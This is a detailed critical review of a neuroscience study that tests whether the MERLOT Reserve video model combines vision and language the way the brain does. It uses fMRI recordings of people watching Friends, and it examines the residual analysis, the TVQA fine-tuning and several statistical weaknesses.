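# Dong and Toneva's brain-recording test of how video models combine vision and language

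## What the study asked and how it compared a model with the brain

A multimodal video model is a neural network that processes a video's frames together with its sound or transcript. Such a model can answer questions about a film quite well while relying almost entirely on one of these inputs, so good answers alone do not show that it combines them. The human brain does combine sight and speech, so Dota Tianai Dong (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics) and Mariya Toneva (Max Planck Institute for Software Systems) used it as a point of comparison. In *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain* (2023), they compared the internal states of one model, MERLOT Reserve, with brain recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*.

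Dong and Toneva found that giving the model the video frames as well as the soundtrack improved its match with brain regions that process language. They found no evidence that the pre-trained model forms brain-relevant information beyond what the frames and soundtrack supply separately, but they did find some evidence of this in one region after training the model further on questions about TV clips.

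"Aligns" in the title refers to brain alignment, meaning how well a model's internal representations predict recorded brain activity for the same stimulus. A representation is the vector of numbers a model computes for an input at a given layer. The study has no bearing on alignment in the AI safety sense, which concerns whether a system acts on human values.

Dong and Toneva presented a first version of the study, *Interpreting Multimodal Video Transformers Using Brain Recordings*, at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. In that version, the extra training did not improve brain alignment. They followed it with a short paper for the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience and then, in November 2023, a preprint that gives the fullest account. On a research page last updated in May 2026, Dong also lists a later title, *Multimodal Video Transformers Partially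 Align with Multimodal Grounding and Compositionality in the Brain*, with a preprint dated 2024.

### Connections and interactions

The study depends on distinguishing two meanings of "integration". Dong and Toneva took their terms from Liang, Zadeh and Morency's survey *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), in which a modality is a channel such as image, sound or text.

A cross-modal connection is information that vision and language share, so that one helps predict the other. Suppose a character offers a guest "some more..." and a slamming door drowns out the last word. A cup on the table makes "coffee" a more likely guess.

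A multimodal interaction is new information that arises only when vision and language are combined. Suppose a character says "What a lovely haircut" while rolling their eyes. By themselves, the words would be praise, and the eye-roll would show exasperation without showing what caused it, but together they make the remark an insult.

Liang and colleagues distinguish connections, which are present in the data whether or not any system picks them up, from interactions, which arise only when a system processes the modalities together for a task. Their definition of interaction is broader than Dong and Toneva's because it includes redundant interactions, in which both modalities convey the same information and the combined response is either unchanged or more confident. By that definition, a model that chooses "coffee" more confidently because of the cup shows an interaction. Dong and Toneva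 use the word only for new information, so their negative result on interactions doesn't apply to redundant ones.

### Why a good prediction is not enough

Predicting activity in a brain region that responds to both vision and language is not enough to show that a model combines the two, because models with only one modality can do it too. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), among others, had shown in *The neural architecture of language* that text-only models predict activity in language regions. The problem is worse when people watch films. In *Vision and language representations in multimodal AI models*, representations from vision models and from language models correlated remarkably little with each other, yet both predicted activity in language regions well.

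According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if a model's features successfully predict brain activity, one may conclude that some of the information in those features is also present in the brain activity. For a multimodal model, that shared information could come entirely from the speech.

Dong and Toneva compared MERLOT Reserve with itself. They fed it a clip with frames and sound to get a joint representation, then fed it the same clip with one modality withheld to get an ablated representation. Only the input changes between the two, while the weights and the number of layers stay the same. Comparing the model with a separate language model would mix up the effect of vision with differences in size, architecture and training data.

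They then made two comparisons:

1. To look for connections, they asked whether the joint representation predicts language regions better than the language-only representation does.
2. To look for interactions, they asked whether the joint representation predicts these regions better than the language-only and vision-only representations put together. In practice they removed from the joint representation whatever the two ablated ones linearly predict, and tested whether the remainder still predicts the brain.

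A gain in the first comparison could still come from an interaction, since a representation built on the soundtrack alone would also miss the insult about the haircut. Only the second comparison could show whether it did. Dong and Toneva concentrated on language regions, where they expected the largest effects because MERLOT Reserve was trained to predict hidden speech.

"Language" in these comparisons means the soundtrack given to the model, which for a sitcom includes tone of voice and audience laughter as well as words. The language-only condition therefore gives the model more information than a transcript would. For example, a sarcastic voice could convey some of what rolled eyes would.

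### The model

Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *MERLOT Reserve*, built the model in two sizes, and Dong and Toneva used the smaller, "base" version. The model splits a video into five-second segments. Its input from each segment is the middle frame and either the words or the sound.

Separate encoders process the modalities first. A 12-layer image encoder turns each frame into a grid of vectors, and a 12-layer audio encoder does the same for the sound, which it takes in three equal pieces per segment. A 4-layer text encoder turns each short phrase into a single vector. The image and audio vectors then pass to a joint encoder, a 12-layer transformer with vectors of 768 numbers. In this transformer, the vector at each position depends on the vectors at all other positions, both earlier and later, so the frames and sound of a whole clip can affect one another. The model can combine vision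 and language only in this joint encoder.

Zellers and colleagues pre-trained the model on 20 million YouTube videos. They replaced a quarter of the text and audio pieces with a placeholder, the MASK token, and trained the model to pick out what belonged there. For a hidden phrase, the joint encoder produces a vector $\hat{w}_t$ at the MASK, and the text encoder separately produces a vector $w_t$ for the true phrase. Training minimises

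$$-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\exp(\sigma\,\hat{w}_t\cdot w_t)}{\sum_{w\in W}\exp(\sigma\,\hat{w}_t\cdot w)}$$

where $W$ is the set of candidate phrases in the training batch and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor. The loss is small when the vector at the MASK lies close to the true phrase and far from all the others. They added the same loss with the roles of guess and target swapped, a matching pair for hidden audio, and a further loss that matches each frame to the transcript.

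The training objective directly rewards connections between vision and language, since a visible cup helps the model pick the right phrase, but it does not force the model to use those connections. Zellers and colleagues warn that in joint training, models often ignore the images and guess hidden words from neighbouring words. They designed their training to reduce this problem, but neighbouring speech is still a strong clue to missing speech, so it was unclear how much the finished model relied on the images.

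To represent a clip, Dong and Toneva gave the model the frames and sound, placed a MASK token at the end, and took the vector at that token from each of the 12 joint layers. The model would use this vector to guess the missing speech. The comparison with the brain therefore excludes any information at other positions that the model does not carry over to the MASK token.

### The recordings and the clips

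The brain data come from the Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal, which recorded the same six people for years using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The method measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect neural activity slowly and indirectly, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. According to the project's *Datasets* page, the participants were three women and three men, aged 31 to 47 at recruitment. Three were native French speakers, but all had advanced English and watched *Friends* in English. Each episode ran in two parts to allow for breaks. The scanner produced one image of the brain every 1.49 seconds, an interval called the repetition time (TR).

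Dong and Toneva cut 1,075 clips of 35 seconds each from the show. Each clip has seven five-second segments, so the model received seven still frames and 35 seconds of continuous sound. The viewers saw the moving picture, but the model's input did not include an eye-roll that fell between two frames.

A new clip starts every three seconds, or about every second brain image, so the 1,075 clips cover about 54 minutes of television. The recordings could have supported a much larger sample, since Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec (2025) report in *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* that the finished *Friends* collection has 70 hours per person.

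Dong and Toneva's November preprint gives ten episodes of *Friends* as the source of the 54 minutes of clips. *Modeling Brain Responses to Video Stimuli Using Multimodal Video Transformers*, their conference paper, gives three episodes for the same number of clips of the same length. An episode lasts about 22 minutes, so 54 minutes fits three episodes much better than ten, unless they took only about five minutes from each. The difference matters a little, because ten episodes would offer a wider range of scenes.

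### From a representation to a score

The study compares the video model with the brain using an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's activity from the video model's representations. For one layer and one viewer, the representations form a table $X$ with 1,075 rows, one per clip, and 768 columns. The activity of a voxel $v$ is a column $y_v$ of 1,075 values, also one per clip.

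Dong and Toneva had to choose a single brain image to pair with each clip, because the last segment of a clip spans about three images and the fMRI signal lags the stimulus by several seconds. They inspected the options and kept the best fit, which was the first image, at the onset of the last segment, for language regions and the last image for visual regions. The choice for language regions is slightly odd, because at that moment the viewer has not yet heard the final five seconds of dialogue, which the model has already processed. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the more usual solution, which is to enter the features at several delays and use the regression to find the best mix for each voxel. An image picked by inspection may fit best partly by chance, although both sides of each comparison use the same image.

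The regression itself is linear, with a ridge penalty. For each voxel it finds the weights $w_v$ that minimise

$$\lVert y_v - Xw_v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w_v\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty is needed because there are 768 weights and only about 900 clips to fit them on, so an unpenalised regression could reproduce its training data almost perfectly but fail on new clips.

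To guard further against overfitting, Dong and Toneva used six-fold cross-validation. They divided the clips into six parts, fitted the weights on five, predicted the sixth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They chose the penalty strength, $\lambda$, by nested cross-validation. Each voxel's score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity on the held-out clips, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

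Overlap between clips could inflate these scores. Clips that start three seconds apart share 32 of their 35 seconds, and fMRI activity changes slowly. Dong and Toneva do not specify whether each of the six parts was a continuous stretch of the show. If they assigned clips to parts at random, nearly every test clip had a close copy in the training data. If each part was continuous, only the clips near the borders would be affected. The comparison of joint with ablated representations is less vulnerable to this problem than the absolute scores, because the overlap would raise the scores of both, though not necessarily equally.

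Many voxels carry no signal that the model could predict, so Dong and Toneva averaged the correlations over viewers and over only the voxels that the encoding model predicted significantly, as determined by one-sample t-tests. To compare two conditions, they first selected the voxels that the joint representation predicted significantly in any of its 12 layers. They then averaged the ablated representation's correlations over only the selected voxels that it also predicted significantly. The two averages can therefore cover somewhat different voxels. Because the second average excludes voxels that the ablated representation did not predict significantly, this step on its own would tend to understate the joint representation's advantage.

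Even a perfect model of the stimulus would not reach a correlation of 1, because fMRI recordings are noisy. A noise ceiling estimates the best prediction the data allow. Dong and Toneva followed Schrimpf and colleagues and estimated it by predicting one viewer's brain activity from the activity of the others, averaging over all combinations of viewers. Another method is to show one person the same stimulus repeatedly and measure how much of the response recurs. Dong and Toneva's method captures only what viewers have in common, so responses peculiar to one person count as noise, even if they are perfectly regular. Dividing a model's score by the ceiling shows how much of the best possible prediction it achieves. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, a related procedure on another fMRI dataset gave a ceiling of 0.32, so a raw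 correlation of 0.16 there would be half of what the data allow.

To give a sense of scale, Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to predict brain recordings from four of the same six people, described in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*. Their baseline, a linear model built on visual, audio and language features, reached a mean correlation of 0.20 on a held-out season of *Friends* and 0.09 on films unlike the training material. These figures are not directly comparable with Dong and Toneva's, which are averages across selected voxels, because Gifford, Bersch and colleagues averaged across 1,000 patches covering the whole brain.

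## Whether seeing the video helps the model match language regions

With their first comparison, Dong and Toneva tested whether video frames improve the model's match with language regions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The joint and language-only representations differ only in whether the model also receives the frames.
2. The joint representation predicts activity in language regions better than the language-only representation does.
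3. The frames therefore add information that helps to predict these regions.
4. This information is unlikely to be purely visual, because the regions process language and the frames alone predict them poorly.
5. So the frames improve the model's representation of language, which means that the model has learned a connection between vision and language that is relevant to the brain.

Premise 1 holds by design, although a model pre-trained on videos may perform poorly without the pictures. Premise 2 is the experimental result, and premise 4 is the most open to dispute.

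### Where the gains appeared

Averaged over the language regions, the joint representation scored significantly higher than the language-only one at layers 1, 9, 10 and 11 of the 12-layer joint encoder. Individual brain maps at layer 10 show the improvement in all six viewers. Dong and Toneva contrast this late peak in improvement with text-only models such as BERT and GPT-2, whose middle layers match the brain best. This comparison is loose because it sets the gain from adding vision against the text-only models' overall scores.

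Dong and Toneva then pooled the 12 layers and looked at each region separately. They found significant gains in the angular gyrus, the right middle frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate cortex. The angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, responds to meaning from both vision and language, and the model predicted its activity better than that of any other region.

Dong and Toneva also count the anterior temporal lobe among the regions that combine modalities, because damage there impairs the recognition of meaning. The model predicted activity in this region poorly, and they conclude that the benefit they found reflects far less than the full range of integration in the brain.

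### The same test in visual regions

In an appendix, Dong and Toneva ran the reverse comparison and found that the joint representation predicted visual regions better than the vision-only one at layers 4 to 12. The gains extended from areas that respond to objects, faces and scenes to the early visual areas, including V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

Withholding the sound lowered scores in visual regions more than withholding the frames lowered them in language regions. Dong and Toneva infer that language dominates the representation at the MASK token, which is plausible because training shaped that vector to match hidden speech. But that training also makes the vision-only representation a weak baseline, because without sound the model must predict speech from pictures, and its vector may hold little of what the pictures show.

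Dong and Toneva suggest that language information may benefit the whole visual system, including early areas. This is hard to reconcile with work from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. In *The extended language network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2025) analysed scans of 772 people and found that the response of visual areas to written sentences did not carry over to speech. They take this to rule out linguistic processing in the primary visual cortex (V1) in sighted people.

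The soundtrack probably helps predict V1 because it correlates with the picture. In a sitcom, for example, a new scene often brings both a new set and new voices. So if adding a modality improves predictions for a region, that does not show that the region processes that modality. The same applies when adding video frames improves predictions for language regions.

### Does vision help the model guess hidden speech?

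Dong and Toneva proposed that the frames improve the match with language regions because they help the model guess hidden speech, as it learned to do in pre-training. They tested this in three steps:

1. They passed the true hidden sound through the model's audio encoder and took the vector from its last layer. Pre-training pushes the model's guess at the MASK token towards this encoding.
2. They used a ridge regression to predict the joint representation from this vector, and subtracted the prediction. They did the same for the language-only representation.
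3. They tested how well the two remainders predict the brain.

In the angular gyrus, the removal significantly lowered the scores of both representations, after which the two no longer differed significantly. In the right middle frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate cortex, the joint representation kept its advantage. Dong and Toneva suspect that these two regions reflect higher-level connections, beyond the statistical link between what is visible and what is said. But plain visual information unrelated to the hidden sound would also survive the removal.

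Dong and Toneva write in their abstract that vision "enhances masked prediction performance", but the analysis does not establish this. The natural test is to measure how often the model identifies the hidden sound with and without the video frames, and they do not report those figures.

Dong and Toneva measured brain alignment after removing the true sound, which is indirect evidence of whether the frames bring the model's guess closer to that sound. If they do, the advantage from vision should disappear after the removal, as it did in the angular gyrus. However, it could also disappear for other reasons. The vector for the true sound reflects voices and laughter as well as words, so removing it also removes any visual information that correlates with them, such as which characters are on screen. The removal also lowered both scores, which left less room for a difference, and with six viewers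 a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. Showing that the advantage itself shrank significantly would have been more convincing.

Timing is also a problem. The MASK token is at the end of the clip, but the brain image comes from the start of the clip's last five seconds. Dong and Toneva do not specify which stretch of sound they removed, but the viewer had probably not heard it yet when the image was taken. If so, whatever the sound shares with the brain activity must either last several seconds, like the topic of a conversation, or reflect the viewer's anticipation of what comes next.

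### Correct frames against random frames

As a different control, in their 2023 conference paper, Dong and Toneva gave the model automatically transcribed subtitles instead of sound and paired them with either the correct frames or frames from a randomly chosen clip. The correct frames significantly improved predictions in the angular gyrus and in the posterolateral temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, an area associated with the meanings of words and phrases.

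Dong and Toneva added this control because an earlier result was ambiguous. Layers 3 to 10 of the joint encoder had predicted activity across the brain better than the model's text encoder did, but the text encoder has only 4 layers, so the gain could have come from processing the text through more layers.

When the comparison uses random frames, both conditions have the same depth of processing and include pictures from *Friends*. The gain must therefore depend on whether the frames belong with the dialogue, not on the presence of pictures or the general look of the show.

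The random frames might mislead the model, in which case part of the gap would reflect that harm. The later preprint avoids this problem by leaving the frames out. Neither control rules out a purely visual contribution, because only the correct frames show what the viewer was seeing.

The angular gyrus is the only region with a significant gain in both versions. The result therefore holds for two kinds of language input and two kinds of control, but the versions are not independent replications because they used the same six viewers and the same show.

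The gain in the posterolateral temporal lobe did not recur when the model received the soundtrack. The earlier gain may have come from the pictures making up for the large amount of language missing from the subtitles, since the model could take at most three words per frame, or 21 words for 35 seconds of dialogue. Dong and Toneva similarly suggested that the text may not capture all of the brain's response to language, and that vision may fill the gap without brain-like integration.

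### Is the gain only visual information?

Dong and Toneva answer this objection with premise 4. They argue that the regions are known to support language and that the vision-only representation does not predict them strongly, but neither reason is decisive.

Language regions respond to wordless material. Sueoka, Paunov and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, measured how strongly activity in five core language areas correlates across people given the same material. The mean correlation was 0.295 for spoken material such as stories and dialogue, 0.164 for material with a storyline but no language, such as a clip from *Mr. Bean*, and 0.016 for flute music and kaleidoscope patterns. Video frames could therefore help to predict activity in language areas simply by conveying what is happening. The correlation for wordless material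 was higher in the anterior temporal area than in most of the others, so MERLOT Reserve's poor predictions in the anterior temporal lobe were probably not due to a lack of signal.

Those five areas did not include the angular gyrus, but Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) examined it in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. They analysed scans of 21 people who judged whether an event was plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse. People saw the event as either a sentence or a line drawing. In five of the six language areas examined, judging sentences produced the strongest average response of any condition. In the sixth, the angular gyrus, responses to sentences and pictures did not differ significantly. A purely visual contribution is therefore hardest to dismiss in the region where Dong and Toneva's finding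 is most consistent.

As for the weak vision-only predictions, a weak predictor can still improve a stronger one. When two predictors are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the outcome add up. Suppose the language-only representation reached a correlation of 0.20 and the vision-only representation only 0.10. Together they could reach

$$\sqrt{0.20^2+0.10^2}\approx 0.22$$

even if the model had made no connection between the two. Real representations of a scene's pictures and speech will overlap somewhat, but *Vision and language representations in multimodal AI models* found remarkably little correlation between them during film viewing.

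The comparison is therefore better evidence for premise 3, that the video frames add information relevant to these regions, than for the conclusion that the frames improve how the model represents language.

### Whether the angular gyrus is a language region

Dong and Toneva based their language regions on a 2010 paper by Fedorenko and colleagues. Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, has since changed its view of the angular gyrus. *The internal architecture of language*, EvLab's May 2024 summary, says that the language area in the angular gyrus was originally included in the language network but "consistently separates" from the other left-hemisphere areas, both during tasks and in patterns of correlated activity while people rest or listen to stories.

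In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) define the core language network as areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. They place the right-hemisphere counterparts of these areas, along with areas on the midline of the brain, in an "extended" network whose contribution is still being studied. By this definition, none of the three regions that showed a gain in the preprint is part of the core network.

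The laboratory's latest map, by Wolna and colleagues, has appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in July 2026. Their search of the whole brain found 27 areas, none of which is labelled as the angular gyrus. But when they looked inside the angular gyrus as a standard anatomical atlas outlines it, they found voxels on both sides of the brain that respond more to language than to a demanding memory task. They caution that areas they class as selective for language may also respond to non-linguistic meaning, which is the possibility that matters here.

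Wolna and colleagues also found that whole anatomical regions look much less selective for language than each person's most language-responsive voxels. Dong and Toneva do not describe a scan to locate these voxels in their viewers. They selected voxels that the joint representation predicted well, so their score for the angular gyrus may include voxels that have little to do with language.

Other neuroscientists reject the idea of a bounded language network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that localising functions in this way does not adequately explain how the brain relates to behaviour. On their view, the angular gyrus could well count as a language region, but so could much of the rest of the brain, so the label would not rule out a visual response.

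Dong and Toneva treat the angular gyrus as a language region when they dismiss a purely visual contribution, but as a region that combines vision and language when they explain the gain. These two treatments are in tension, and stronger evidence that the region responds to meaning from pictures weakens the case for premise 4.

### Timing, statistics and overlapping clips

Dong and Toneva chose among three candidate brain images by inspection, which could have exaggerated the difference between conditions if they looked at that difference when choosing, but need not have favoured the joint representation if they judged by overall fit. They describe the procedure only as a heuristic for finding the best image for each contrast. The image for visual regions also comes about three seconds later than the one for language regions, which makes their effect sizes harder to compare. Reporting the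 results for all three images would have shown how much the choice matters.

The statistical evidence is thin. Dong and Toneva tested 12 layers and several regions at a threshold of p < 0.05, and they mention no correction for multiple tests. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive ($1-0.95^{12}$). Four significant layers are more than expected by chance, but adjacent layers have similar representations, so layers 9 to 11 may count as a single finding.

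Dong and Toneva do not specify whether the data points in the regional tests were viewers, layers or viewer-layer combinations. If they counted each layer as a separate observation, the tests would overstate the evidence. If they used only the six viewers, the conference paper's Wilcoxon signed-rank test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.031, even if all six showed a gain. That p-value would not be significant after a standard Bonferroni correction for just two regions.

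Wolna and colleagues also did not correct for the number of regions, reasoning that they were asking a separate question about each one. But they had hundreds of participants, and they note that most of their critical effects would survive a correction. Ivanova and colleagues did correct for the number of regions when analyzing individual areas, as did Sueoka and colleagues.

The overlap between clips may be a more serious problem, because the 1,075 clips cover only about 92 non-overlapping 35-second stretches. If Dong and Toneva divided the clips at random for cross-validation, the regression could predict the brain recording for a test clip from near-copies of that clip in the training data. Frames would make this easier because sets and costumes stay the same throughout a scene and so help identify it. The joint representation could then beat the language-only one without any connection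 between vision and language. Correct frames could beat random ones for the same reason, so the conference paper's control does not rule out this explanation. Testing on whole episodes excluded from the training data would solve the problem.

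## Whether the model forms new information from both, before and after fine-tuning

Dong and Toneva use residual analysis to look for multimodal interactions. They remove the information in the two ablated representations from the joint representation, then test whether what remains still predicts brain recordings. The remainder did not predict them in the pre-trained model. After they fine-tuned the model on questions about TV clips, it predicted recordings from the angular gyrus, but the two tests differ in so many ways that the fine-tuning may not be the reason.

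### How residual analysis works

Let $B$ be a table of joint representations, with one row per clip, and let $A$ be a table of the representations to remove. A ridge regression predicts $B$ from $A$, and subtracting the prediction leaves the remainder $R$:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\lVert B-AW\rVert^2+\mu\lVert W\rVert^2,\qquad R=B-A\hat W$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. An encoding model then predicts each voxel from $R$ instead of $B$. In the search for interactions, $A$ contains both ablated representations.

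A toy example shows what survives. Let $l$ be +1 when a character's words are kind and −1 when they are unkind, and let $v$ be +1 when the face is friendly and −1 when it is hostile. The product $v\cdot l$ is +1 when face and words agree and −1 when they clash, as in the remark about the haircut. If $v$ and $l$ are independent and each value is equally common, the product is uncorrelated with either of them. For $v$, the covariance is

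$$E[v\cdot vl]=E[v^2l]=E[l]=0$$

and the same holds for $l$. A regression on $v$ and $l$ therefore predicts nothing of the product, which survives the removal intact. Anything linear in $v$ or $l$, such as $2v+3l$, disappears (apart from a trace left by the penalty). A voxel that responds to the clash would still be predictable from the remainder, but a voxel that responds only to faces would not.

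Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, had used residual analysis to study how the brain combines words. "Mary finished the apple" implies eating, though no single word means that. They took a language model's representation of a passage, removed what the vectors for individual words predict, and tested whether the remainder predicted fMRI recordings of nine people reading a chapter of a novel. The full representation predicted all the language regions they examined, including the angular gyrus. The remainder predicted a significant share of voxels only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. Residual analysis can therefore detect an effect in fMRI data, so a null result is some evidence that an effect is absent.

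### What the remainder may contain

Reviewers of that earlier study asked Toneva and colleagues what the remainder represents. One points out in Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information* (2022) that neither "two hundred" nor "kick the bucket" has a meaning that can be predicted linearly from its words, the first because it follows a different kind of regular rule and the second because it is an idiom with a meaning of its own. Another reviewer, Katrin Erk, objected that the manuscript used one term both for a mathematical object and for something people understand, and Toneva and colleagues then separated the two. Dong and Toneva's study calls for a similar distinction between the remainder, which is a mathematical object, and an interaction, which is a claim about what information the model has formed.

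A nonlinear feature of one modality can be mistaken for an interaction. Suppose the face can also be neutral, so that $v$ is −1, 0 or +1, each equally often. Then $v^2$ is 1 when the face shows emotion and 0 when it is neutral. This feature is purely visual but uncorrelated with $v$. If the joint representation contains $v^2$ and the vision-only representation contains only $v$, then $v^2$ remains after the removal. Comparing the model with itself makes this less likely, because the same layers process the frames in both conditions and may well compute $v^2$ in both. But withholding the sound can change what the model carries over to the MASK token.

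The method can also remove a real interaction if that interaction correlates with one modality. If nine in ten lines are kind, as they might be in a gentle sitcom, a hostile face nearly always means a clash. The correlation between $v\cdot l$ and $v$ is then $E[l]=0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the face alone predicts 64% of the variance in the product, and the method leaves only 36%. Natural video has many such correlations, which an experimenter could avoid by writing balanced scenes.

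The two ablated representations together supply up to 1,536 predictors, more than the 1,075 clips. Without a penalty, the regression could fit the joint representation of its training clips exactly, including interactions, and leave nothing to test. Too strong a penalty would leave behind single-modality information that the encoding model could pick up, so the result depends partly on the penalty strength, $\mu$.

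### The null result in the pre-trained model

Dong and Toneva found that the remainder from the pre-trained model did not predict any language region significantly better than a random baseline. This included the angular gyrus, the region they focused on.

One of Dong and Toneva's two explanations is that the pre-training objective is too weak. The model learns to use one modality to predict the other, but may not learn anything that goes beyond both. This is plausible, though the objective must reward some interactions between the modalities. For example, recognising the haircut remark as an insult would help the model predict an offended reply. Such cases may be too rare, or the neighbouring speech may give enough of a clue on its own.

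The other explanation is that the clips rarely require viewers to combine vision and language. One modality may dominate a scene, and people who are just watching may overlook the other. The viewers' brains would then show little integration for the test to detect, and the result would be almost no evidence about the model.

The model may also form interactions that the test missed, either because the regression removed them or because the effect was too small to detect in six viewers. Dong and Toneva write that current models "fall short of capturing multimodal interactions", but a null result from one model can't support such a broad claim. A later study of other models, *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli*, found information beyond single-modality features in language and visual regions.

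### Fine-tuning on questions about TV clips

To test their two explanations, Dong and Toneva fine-tuned the model on TVQA, a dataset of 152,545 multiple-choice questions about 21,793 clips from six American TV shows, including *Friends*. They expected the task to teach the model to combine vision and language, and the clips to contain more moments where combining them helps.

Each question has five possible answers and an approximate time for the relevant moment. The fine-tuning used 35 seconds of video around that moment. For each possible answer, the model received the frames with two sequences, one with the soundtrack and one with subtitles. Both also contained the question, that answer and a MASK token. A linear layer turned the vector at each MASK token into a score, and training raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the sound and subtitle versions.

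To compare the model with the brain, Dong and Toneva used brain recordings from five viewers and 400 questions about *Friends* from TVQA's validation set, which is separate from its training questions. They paired each clip with one brain image. The model received the frames, the soundtrack and the question text, and they took its representation from the sequence containing the correct answer. The model therefore had the question and its correct answer, which the viewers never saw.

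Fine-tuning improved the model's alignment with brain activity in the angular gyrus, mainly in the early and middle layers. In the other language regions, those layers matched the brain about as well as before. The fine-tuned model's top layers answered questions best but predicted brain activity significantly worse than the same layers of the pre-trained model. When Dong and Toneva removed both ablated representations from the fine-tuned model's joint representation, the remainder predicted activity in the angular gyrus better than a random baseline.

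The drop in the top layers makes sense, because those layers have to choose among five answers and the viewers were not choosing anything. The size of the drop is less certain, because the way Dong and Toneva selected voxels favours the pre-trained model here, as it favoured the ablated representations in the first comparison. The gain in the angular gyrus is a little more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

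Dong and Toneva measured accuracy at each layer by feeding that layer's representation to the final scoring layer, which had been trained on the top layer's output. An early layer could hold the information needed for an answer in a form that the scoring layer cannot use. So low accuracy in the early and middle layers, where brain alignment improved, does not show that the improvement is unrelated to the task.

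### Whether TVQA requires both modalities

TVQA's questions are meant to require both vision and language. Crowdworkers were asked to write each question in two parts, one about an event and one that places it in time, such as "What does Phoebe do after saying she has only had six drinks?" To answer, a model should need the dialogue to find the line and the video to identify what Phoebe does next.

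In practice, a model can often answer questions about a video without forming new information from the picture and dialogue together. Winterbottom, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On Modality Bias in the TVQA Dataset*, trained versions of a simple model on different inputs. It answered 68% of questions correctly with subtitles alone, about 45% with video alone, and 72% with both, where guessing would give 20%. When trained with subtitles, the model learned on average to suppress the video's contribution. It processes subtitles and visual features in separate streams and adds their answer scores at the end, so it has almost no way to form an interaction between the picture and the dialogue. Its 72% was still among the best results at the time.

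Even the video-only score may depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found that a language model given only the questions and possible answers chose correctly 49% of the time on TVQA.

The most direct evidence comes from *Read, Look or Listen?* (Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz, 2023), which studied the same dataset and also used MERLOT Reserve. Madvil and colleagues showed people 650 questions about *Friends* with only the images, only the sound or only the subtitles, then trained classifiers on the results to label the rest of the validation set. They estimate that almost 99% of the questions can be answered from a single modality, and more than 70% from each of at least two modalities on its own. The exact figures are uncertain because the classifiers were right only 74% to 81% of the time in testing and some people may have guessed from the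 wording. The overall results agree with the other studies, except that Madvil and colleagues found no bias towards text in the questions.

They also tested a fine-tuned MERLOT Reserve with parts of its input missing:

| Input | Accuracy on TVQA |
|---|---|
| Images, sound and subtitles | 81% |
| Subtitles only | 69% |
| Sound only | 68% |
| Images only | 57% |

The model scores higher with all three inputs, but it could do so without integrating them, because different questions can be answered from different inputs. A better test is a set of 150 new questions that people could not answer from one modality alone. The model got 41% of these right, about half its usual score. That is still above chance, so the model may integrate the inputs to some extent, though a few of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out.

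Another dataset, LifeQA, is similar to TVQA in this respect. *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024) found that only 2% of LifeQA's questions require both video and subtitles.

Dong and Toneva's fine-tuned model answered many questions with a modality missing, and they list TVQA's biases as a limitation. Fine-tuning could still have taught the model some interactions, since a model can learn more than a task requires. But the biases remove the main reason to expect this, because training mostly rewarded better use of the dialogue or the picture on its own.

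### Whether fine-tuning created the interaction

Dong and Toneva attribute the gain in the angular gyrus partly to multimodal interactions. To show that fine-tuning produced these, they would need to compare the two models on the same clips. The residual tests they report fill only two of the four cells:

| | Original clips (1,075 images, six viewers) | TVQA clips (400 images, five viewers) |
|---|---|---|
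| Pre-trained model | No better than baseline | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned model | Not reported | Better than baseline in the angular gyrus |

The null and positive results differ not only in the model but also in the clips, the viewers, the number of brain images and the text in the input. Dong and Toneva's second hypothesis implies that the TVQA clips should contain more moments that call for integration. If so, the pre-trained model might have shown a remainder on them too.

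A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other also don't establish a difference between them. For example, the remainder might beat the baseline by 0.04 in the fine-tuned model and by 0.02 in the pre-trained one, each with a standard error of 0.015. Only the fine-tuned model's result would be significant. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference between the models would be 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.021, which could easily arise by chance.

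The sizes of the two effects are also not comparable, because the noise ceilings differ. Dong and Toneva report high, stable ceilings for the original clips and low, more variable ones for the TVQA clips, which they attribute to the smaller number of images and to sampling one image per clip instead of a continuous stretch. Dividing by a low ceiling makes a score look larger, though it cannot by itself make a remainder significant if the same ceiling applies to the baseline. The smaller sample also affects the removal step, since even one ablated representation has more dimensions (768) than there are TVQA clips (400).

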